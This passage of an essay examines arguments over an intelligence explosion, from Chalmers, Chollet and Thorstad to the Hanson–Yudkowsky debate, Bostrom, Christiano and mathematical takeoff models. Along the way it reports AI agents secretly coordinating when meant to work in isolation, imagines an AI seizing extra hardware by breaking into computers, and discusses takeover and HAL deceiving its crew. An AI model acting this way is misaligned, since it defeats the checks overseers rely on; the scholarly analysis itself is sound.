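- *Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters. Machines could build better machines, but something prevents it or nobody wants it.

If intelligence has a maximum, Chalmers thinks it would be surprising for evolution to have stopped close to it. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with Dennett, he says that the hundred billion or so human minds so far fill only the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds. That is a good reason to think smarter minds are possible, though it doesn't show that a series of improvements would reach them. A designer who improves a system by small steps can get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers answers that there are very many directions in which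 to improve a mind, and that an intelligent designer, unlike evolution, can also leap to a quite different design.

He expects motivation to be the most likely obstacle. People may decide against building such machines, or an AI+ may conclude that a successor is not in its interests, like the machine in Good's science fiction story that feared for its job. He put the question to cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, who might have a role in prevention. They agreed that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Good had reached the same view of national rivalry by 1998.

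### Does computational difficulty set a limit?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, because every machine in the chain exceeds its creator by at least δ. That is correct, but defining the steps this way doesn't show that such machines are possible, so McDermott's objection becomes a doubt about the proportionality thesis.

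McDermott's other objection, which is also the title of his 2012 paper, is that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe this is false, though nobody has proved it. If McDermott were right, Chalmers's route from AI to AI+ would probably be closed.

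Muehlhauser and Salamon answered McDermott in a passage that Muehlhauser posted to *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers*, a LessWrong discussion. McDermott had required each improved program to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in a class that is probably intractable. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to outperform people by a wide margin. For example, nobody knows a fast method that is guaranteed to find the shortest tour of any set of towns, but ordinary software finds very good tours and would beat a human planner. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott read the rebuttal and agreed with it.

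A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that McDermott had also doubted whether any existing method is "extendible enough". That doubt is still reasonable, because machine learning may take AI somewhat past the best people and no further. Chalmers says that one method has to work only for the first small step, after which the smarter machines will find new methods. This is plausible, but it assumes that smarter machines will be sufficiently better at finding methods, which is the proportionality thesis again.

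### Surroundings and bottlenecks

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that a mind is always part of a larger system, so nobody can make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its situation. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild, outside human culture, never develop human intelligence.

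Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He denied that any serious writer thinks problem-solving can go on without an environment. He argued that evolution had no reason to build into the brain what every normal childhood supplies, so the children's failure to develop doesn't show that a designer couldn't supply it another way. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned from a large store of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero played only against itself and became far better than any person in three days. Chalmers gives a similar answer to critics who stress the body and culture. If intelligence requires them, engineers can give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems.

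These replies show that a machine could get the surroundings it needs, but not that those surroundings would keep up as it improved. AlphaGo Zero could learn quickly because a game of Go happens entirely inside the computer and the rules determine who has won. An AI trying to improve AI has to train models and test what they can do, which takes chips and time.

In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His example is science, which constantly improves its own instruments and methods but, in his view, has progressed steadily rather than exponentially.

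Science differs somewhat from AI that improves AI. Better instruments don't change scientists' brains, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the researcher, and developers can copy that researcher many times. Still, the number of scientists has also grown enormously. If scientific progress has been no more than steady despite this, adding researchers doesn't guarantee acceleration, and the analogy gives Chollet's argument some support.

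Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. In his example, AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit, but the remaining tenth would take as long as ever, so the whole process could run at most ten times as fast. But if AI research ran ten times as fast, a year's progress would take about five weeks, and most people would call that an explosion. If AI could speed up only half of the work, the limit would be a factor of two, which nobody would call an explosion. The force of the objection depends on how large the fixed part is, and on whether smarter researchers could find ways of needing less of it, for instance by choosing their experiments better.

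Chalmers neglects the time that physical work takes when he argues from speed. Even if intelligence had nearly reached its limit, he says, one could imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But most of that project's money went on the plants that produced its uranium and plutonium, and a being that did five years of thinking in a second would still have had to wait for those plants.

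### Harder ideas, physical limits and hardware

Thorstad has two general objections to expecting fast growth to last. One is that the claim that it will last is improbable to begin with, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence. The other is that fast growth often stops. According to a well-known model from 1960, the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population grew very fast for a while, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion.

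Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are warier and swim deeper. He says that economists have found the same pattern in drug research, farming and chip-making, and he argues that AI researchers would face it too. He is probably right that ideas for improving AI will get harder to find. An explosion could still occur if AI's ability to do research grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, which might happen because each improvement could produce more and better AI researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. He also allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for progress a little beyond the present, but they matter when they compound over many rounds of improvement.

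Physical limits will certainly stop growth at some point. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, that packing in more of them risks overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit but doesn't think people are anywhere near it. The size of an atom doesn't show that the limit lies below superintelligence. These limits are a stronger objection to an explosion that depends on ever-better chips than to one driven by software.

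Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each field.

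Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo points, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are too vague to define a 10% gain.

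Part of the disagreement is about time. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an explosion. Chalmers's "soon after" means within decades, so twenty years would make his conclusion true. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this conclusion was too weak to be significant, since IQ scores have been rising by three points a decade and culture develops as well. Chalmers answered that 90 points in 300 years would bring people to the level of AI+ at best. If his premises are true, they establish superintelligence within a few decades of AI+, but they leave open whether progress would ever speed up so much that years of it took only months.

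### Is intelligence one quantity?

Talk of 10% gains treats intelligence as a single thing that a system can have more or less of. In another clip, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet questions the definition of intelligence that he says is implicit in the idea of an explosion. According to The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode.

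Chollet's essay went further and said that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession has no favourite, and after *M* heads and *N* tails it gives the next flip this probability of heads:

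$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, it therefore gives tails one chance in six. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it does equally well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it can't detect a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. The methods tie when averaged over every conceivable sequence, as the theorem says, because nearly all of those sequences have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, so some methods are more general than others there, just as humans, in Yudkowsky's example, can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot.

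So the theorem is no obstacle, but a method can be more general without there being a single scale. Chalmers shows that his argument can do without one. Pick any ability, such as programming, and let *G* be a system's level of it. Let *G′* be the highest level of that ability in any system that it could create. He makes two assumptions: people can create a system with a higher *G* than their own, and whenever one system has a higher *G* than another, its *G′* is higher by at least the same ratio. Suppose people build AI₁, which programs 1.1 times as well as they do. Then

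$$G'(\text{AI}_1) \;\ge\; 1.1 \times G'(\text{people}) \;\ge\; 1.1 \times G(\text{AI}_1)$$

The first inequality is the second assumption, and the last one holds because people were able to create AI₁. AI₁ can therefore build a programmer at least 1.1 times as good as itself, and each later generation can do the same. The argument doesn't use the word "intelligence", and the chain only has to continue for enough generations to get far beyond people. The argument still relies on the proportionality thesis, though, in the form of the assumption about ratios.

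If intelligence is not treated as a single quantity, an explosion in programming ability matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities increase with it. Chalmers says that whether they would is an open question for each ability, though he finds it more plausible for science than for happiness or wisdom. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played Go at a superhuman level but could not design anything. Chalmers suggests, however, that machines that are poor at a task might still be good at building other machines that excel at it.

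On this account, intelligence could explode even if it is a bag of tricks, provided that the tricks used in AI research helped to find more such tricks. But research uses many abilities, including writing code, choosing experiments and judging which results to trust, and if one of them lagged, it would become the bottleneck that Chollet describes. Block's objection and Chollet's are much stronger together than either is alone, but neither shows that AI must lag in an essential ability.

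Thorstad says his reasons for scepticism do not make an explosion physically impossible, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case for one. The idea is coherent, and nobody has refuted it. How likely an explosion is depends on how fast the gains shrink from one generation of machines to the next, and on how much of the work has to wait for chips and experiments that better thinking cannot speed up. Researchers can try to measure both of these factors, which philosophical argument can't settle.

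## One system pulling ahead, or many rising together? Arguments from history

In *2001* the crew face a single machine, but in an intelligence explosion AI could improve very fast in many places at once. If one system, or the company or country that runs it, gets far ahead of everyone else, nobody outside has the power to correct its mistakes. If many systems improve together, people can compare them, use some to check others and learn from the failures of the weaker ones. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so people who argue about which is more likely look for historical precedents. They have reached opposite conclusions largely because they chose different precedents.

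### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated this question in a long series of blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be working on making it safe. They disagreed about whether a single system might go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

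Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement combining published work with a few deep insights of its own to build an AI that could reprogram itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of whose predictions held up better, quotes him as saying that "fast" meant weeks or hours, not years or decades.

One of Yudkowsky's precedents was the origin of life. For billions of years nothing in the universe copied itself. Then one molecule, or a small cycle of them, began making copies with occasional errors, and everything alive today descends from it. The other was the human brain. People and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet only people build technology. In his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky took this as a sign that general intelligence may have a threshold, where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He said the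 evidence suggested this only "lightly", since the two lines separated long enough ago for many changes to add up. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guessed that modelling other minds helped people to model themselves, which led to language, then to politics, and then to pressure to outwit each other.

He also had a reason to distrust graphs of past growth. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve natural selection, and science has left scientists' brains much as they were. An AI that redesigns itself would improve the very thing that does the improving. Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. With a constant investment, returns *y* build up in a straight line, but with reinvestment they grow in proportion to themselves:

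$$y = mt \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = my, \quad\text{so}\quad y = e^{mt}$$

He expected such a loop either to fizzle out or to run away, because growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter on the post objected that *m* can be any number. An economy growing 3% a year and an AI growing 3% an hour obey the same equation, so without an estimate of *m* the equation doesn't favour a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the human timescale covers only a small part of the possible range. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason why an AI's growth should happen to fall between the two. But an AI's growth starts on the human timescale. As another commenter pointed out, people do all the early work on it, and it depends on the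 human economy for its parts.

A sudden increase in hardware might let one AI pull ahead. The brains of our ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, but Yudkowsky thought a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into badly defended ones. An AI that had been improving too slowly to matter could then start improving rapidly, much as a pile of uranium starts a chain reaction once it is large enough. Yudkowsky also expected one big mind to beat many small ones, since four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one person but can't do a person's work.

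Hanson argued from the history of economic growth. In his account the growth rate has jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. He expected another jump, perhaps to an economy that doubles every week to every month, but he doubted that one place would get most of the benefit. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, he estimated, about half of the change came from farmers taking over land and half from their neighbours copying them. The regions that industrialised first got rich, but they needed the rest of the economy to trade with, and others copied them too. Hanson thought the leaders' advantage had shrunk because information leaks more easily than it used to.

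Hanson's favourite example of a self-improving project was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson thinks this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them.

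Near the end of the debate, Hanson estimated that an AI would have to double in strength about sixty times, or more than once every three hours, to go from unimportant to stronger than the whole world in a week. Yudkowsky replied that the week did not cover the whole process, since an AI might take some years to reach the critical point. The next day he wrote that his argument would still hold if the explosion lasted two years. This concession makes his claim much easier to believe, but two years would also give other people time to notice and respond.

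Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about the weakness in the other's precedent. Hanson's growth rates all come from economies in which human brains did the inventing, so they can't show how fast an economy would grow if something else did it. Yudkowsky's precedents involve species, which can't copy each other's advances. He answered that AI projects were like species because they wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other. That isn't true of today's leading language models, which all descend from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Training them also takes far more computing power than a small project in a basement would have. Hanson didn't foresee this path either, and thought computer emulations of human brains would probably come first.

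### Bostrom's fraction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviews the book and describes its central formula:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from people. The *crossover* is Bostrom's term for the moment when the system itself begins to supply most of it.

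An example with invented numbers illustrates why he thought the crossover was important. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort a year and the system supplies 1. If the system becomes twice as able, total effort rises from 101 to 102, and progress hardly speeds up. If the system already supplies 1,000 units, the same doubling raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100, and progress goes almost twice as fast. This assumes constant recalcitrance. If improvements also became twice as hard to find each time the system's ability doubled, progress would not speed up.

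Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff: slow, over decades or centuries; moderate, over months or years; and fast, over minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than the other two. The faster the takeoff, the smaller the lead a project needs to finish before its rivals start. To estimate roughly how far apart AI projects might be, he looked at how many years passed between one country's first nuclear weapon or rocket and the next country's. If the leader is a year ahead and its takeoff lasts a month, it finishes before the runner-up begins. It might then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others.

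Brundage admired the book but thought it "hardly settles the issue", and listed three doubts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, found surprisingly little evidence for what the top of the fraction suggests, that technologies progress faster when they get more funding. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that machines would meet a "wall" of growing complexity, which may also explain why whales and elephants, with brains larger than ours, are not superintelligent. Hanson repeated his old objection that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it."

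Hanson objects that the rest of the world also improves its software, so a project trying to overtake everyone else has to out-innovate all of them together. Bostrom's formula covers the optimisation power applied to one system but not its rivals' progress, so it cannot show that the leader would pull away from them.

### Christiano's weaker systems

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that AI would transform the world quickly, but he rejected the idea that a single powerful system would overtake an otherwise ordinary world. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. By the time a system could take over, he thought, its opponents would have systems nearly as good.

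The case for gradual progress has to explain why chimpanzees, which are genetically very close to people, can't do engineering. Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for engineering, and that once it favoured the abilities people use to build technology and culture, those abilities improved quickly. AI developers select for useful work from the start, so a similar gap shouldn't open up. This is a good reply, but it works only if developers know how to improve all the abilities that matter. If they were stuck on one for years and then solved it, AI could still improve suddenly.

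Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff, which AI Impacts has checked against economic history. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year starts. If the periods could overlap, every fast takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year also at least doubles over the four years ending with that year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. A "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest world economic growth anyone has lived through, and it might last only a few years.

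A slow takeoff would provide warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a later argument between the two men, explains that people could test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond, and get governments involved before the situation became desperate. The article also includes a graph of British output through the Industrial Revolution that looks like one smooth curve. Hanson counted industry as a sharp jump, so the same event can serve as evidence of a break or of continuity, depending on the scale of the graph.

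So far the world has behaved more as Christiano expected, since many people use AI that is well short of superintelligence. But growth is nowhere near 19%, so his test remains undecided. The test could also be settled too late, because a company that kept its best system for its own research might gain a dangerous amount of power before the effects appeared in economic statistics.

### How often technology jumps

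Both sides appealed to how technology normally progresses, which can be checked against past trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a quantity that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth more than 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

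They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but many of the trends were too ragged for the jumps to mean much. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained one. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes these events and suggests reasons for several of them.

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
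|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | About 350 | Planes were already faster than ships but had lacked the range |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by any object | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris and accepted a tiny payload |
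| The ship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400, or 11 to 13 against a steeper trend | One engineer's ambition |

The researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a rough upper limit on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. Its author assumed that a third of those would meet the stricter AI Impacts standard, which would mean large jumps in 8% of the technologies surveyed.

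Two of the AI Impacts cases concern AI. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 show no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Image recognition accuracy shows no such jump in 2012 either, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition and persuaded many researchers to take up such networks. The chess finding is stronger, because the baseline for AlexNet was only two years of results. But it offers only limited reassurance, because the ordinary trend was steep enough to take chess programs from losing to the best human players to beating them easily.

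The survey also cannot rule out a threshold in AI of the kind Yudkowsky described, since several of the exceptions involved one. A plane that can nearly cross the Atlantic sets no record for crossing it, and AI systems that can do nearly all of AI research might likewise speed it up only modestly until they can do the rest. Grace points out that somebody watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles, so people who follow the underlying technology may be able to foresee a threshold that surprises those who watch only the record.

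A jump in a technology does not by itself bring a jump in power. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first Atlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend for short messages, but a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. Even the atomic bomb, the most extreme case in the table, gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, and the country did not get its way against everyone else. I think the bomb is the most useful precedent for Bostrom's question, and it is evidence that a technical lead does not easily turn into domination.

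### A lead of months

Hanson's leaks are easy to see in the present industry. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and none is far ahead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. This is very different from a lone team working in a basement. The comparison covers only public models, though, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released.

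James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in *Science* in 2026, picture the next intelligence explosion as a society of agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. This is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's one big mind, and it fits the way companies already use AI agents in teams. But one company could own the whole society. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. That developer would have Hanson's large community of inventors in-house, and their small insights need not leak to other companies.

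The strongest reason to think that a lead of months could become decisive is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose one company automates its research six months before its nearest rival, and its progress then runs ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. Even if the rival then speeds up just as much and stays six months behind, the gap in capability between their systems will be much larger than before. In practice the speed-up would be gradual, which would make the gap smaller at first. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, for example in cyberspace, and that fear of this could tempt its rivals to strike first.

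Several things could stop one system from pulling ahead. Rivals could steal the leader's methods or work them out from its products. The leader could keep its products off the market, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Chan and colleagues also note that experiments and supply chains would still take time. They add that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that advances which favour defence could make the world more stable.

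The 2008 version of the argument, in which an unknown project overtakes the world within weeks, now looks very unlikely. But one of a few large companies could plausibly pull away from the others over a year or two. The historical precedents can't settle whether this will happen, because none of them involved an invention that took over the work of inventing.

### HAL among many

HAL is closer to Yudkowsky's single mind than to Hanson's economy. It plans alone and in secret, and its crew has no comparable machine on board. In a 2011 public debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared the lone-project scenario to James Bond's villains and Captain Nemo, who out-invent the whole world from an island or a submarine. That objection doesn't apply to HAL, which would have had the same power over its crew even if every company on Earth sold an equally good computer.

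HAL's twin on Earth works as a check because the two machines share no plan, but real copies may be less independent. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through a makeshift message board when they were supposed to work in isolation. Anyone who asked one of those agents to check another could not have relied on the answer.

*2001* also leaves out people who might use a machine like HAL to seize power, and rival companies hurrying to release a better one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by the AI itself. Bowman can end the danger by disconnecting HAL in a single room. If thousands of copies were running in several companies' data centres, and each company feared falling behind, somebody would have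 to persuade the companies to stop together before the copies could all be shut down.

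## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Whether Good's loop runs away depends on how much each machine improves on the last and how long the next one takes to build. Writing the loop as an equation requires stating both assumptions, and a few researchers have done so since the 1980s. Ray Solomonoff, who trained in physics and spent most of his career trying to mechanise inductive reasoning, made an early attempt in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

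Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reduces Solomonoff's idea to a short sum. Computers get faster because engineers keep improving them. Suppose that computers take over the engineering. Whenever their speed doubles, the engineers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, then

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}$$

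Every doubling finishes before the four years are up, so by then the speed has passed every finite level. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this a singularity, which in these models means only a date at which the curve goes to infinity. Chalmers used the same sum for machines that think faster and faster.

Solomonoff's own version also has money in it. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community at the start counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

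$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = 0.173\,c$$

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. The constant 0.173 gives one doubling of *x* every four years when *c* is 1, which was Solomonoff's estimate of the trend in 1985. For any spending above zero, *c* goes to infinity in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy an artificial community as large as the human one, 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and about 21 and a half with a hundredth. Spending a hundred times less makes it take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between researchers and cheaper computing, not from the budget.

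Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that by 2025 the same sum would buy a thousand of them. Ten thousand would then cost 100 million dollars. With spending of ten million dollars a year, growth would become infinite around 2036, if somebody had worked out by then how to program the machines. He didn't believe in the infinity, writing that such results in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years after 2025. He compared the effect to presenting people with relativity, cars, rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers in a single year.

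### One equation with three outcomes

Most later models use a simpler equation, or a close relative of it. Let *A* be an AI system's ability on some measure, and suppose that the speed at which it improves depends on its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, $kA^{p-1}$. The constant *k* sets the initial rate, and the power *p* determines how the rate changes as *A* grows.

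- If *p* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Progress goes on but slows in percentage terms. At *p* = ½, for example, *A* grows roughly as the square of time.
- If *p* is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes, and *A* grows exponentially, like money at compound interest.
- If *p* is above 1, the growth rate rises with *A*. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date.

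At *p* = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, which gives Ord's sum again. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that *p* = 2 was enough to produce an infinity, and looked for the value at which the infinity disappears. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he sets *k* and the starting level to 1, writes the power as (*n* + 1)/*n*, and finds that the level becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. This happens after one unit of time at *p* = 2, after ten at 1.1 and after a hundred at 1.01. The infinity comes later as *p* falls towards 1, and disappears only when *p* reaches 1.

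A curve on its way to infinity can look ordinary for a long time. Moravec's earlier model, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), by Moravec, includes people as well as machines. Computer speed *V* rises exponentially with the world's knowledge *W*. People add knowledge at a steady rate of 1, and computers add it at a rate equal to their speed:

$$V = e^{W}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = 1 + V \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad V = \frac{1}{e^{-t}-1}$$

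In Moravec's model, computer speed becomes infinite at *t* = 0. If speed would double every two years without any help from computers, then computers would be less than 1% faster than that trend predicts fourteen years before *t* = 0, and only about 55% faster three years before it. Moravec called the assumption that speed grows exponentially with knowledge "surely too optimistic", since a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened the assumption considerably, speed still became infinite.

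### What decides the power

To say anything about the real value of *p*, a modeller needs an account of how research works. Recent papers mostly borrow one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is ½, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect that Thorstad compared to fishing in a deep pond.

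With a fixed number of researchers, this equation can't sustain even exponential growth, because the exponent on *A*, 1 − β, is below 1. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

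For AI, modellers usually let *A* stand for efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. They then suppose that AI does research as well as people do. The research labour now comes from copies of the AI, and its amount is the compute *C* that runs them times their efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

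If the stock of chips stays fixed, this is the standard equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β. The power *p* exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that $A^{\beta}$ rises in proportion to all the research ever done, apart from a starting level that soon stops mattering. Doubling the total therefore multiplies *A* by $2^{1/\beta}$, which is 1/β doublings. With crowding, a steadily growing research effort produces λ/β doublings. Each doubling of efficiency in turn doubles the AI workforce, so if one doubling of research produces more than one doubling of efficiency, it also more than doubles the workforce available for further research.

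Suppose λ stays at 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. Twice as many AI researchers then work on the next doubling, but it needs $2^{\beta}$ times as much work, so it takes $2^{\beta-1}$ times as long.

| *r* | *p* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 57 months | 24.6 years | never |
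| 1 | 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 0.5 months | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. Whether that takes six years or twenty-five depends on differences in *r* that are hard to detect in practice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that *r* for software is probably above 1, but the margin is small enough for measurement errors to matter.

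Crowding changes the timetable even when *r* stays the same. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, *r* is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the date when the model reaches infinity moves from 7.7 years to about 15. So *r* determines whether a fully automated loop speeds up, and λ strongly affects how fast. A debate about *r* alone can therefore miss how much time people worried about control would have.

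### Growth faster than any exponential

In the standard equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it runs to infinity on a fixed date. Ord points out that this gap comes from the modeller's choice to use a power of *A*, and that other equations fill it. His example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{t}}$$

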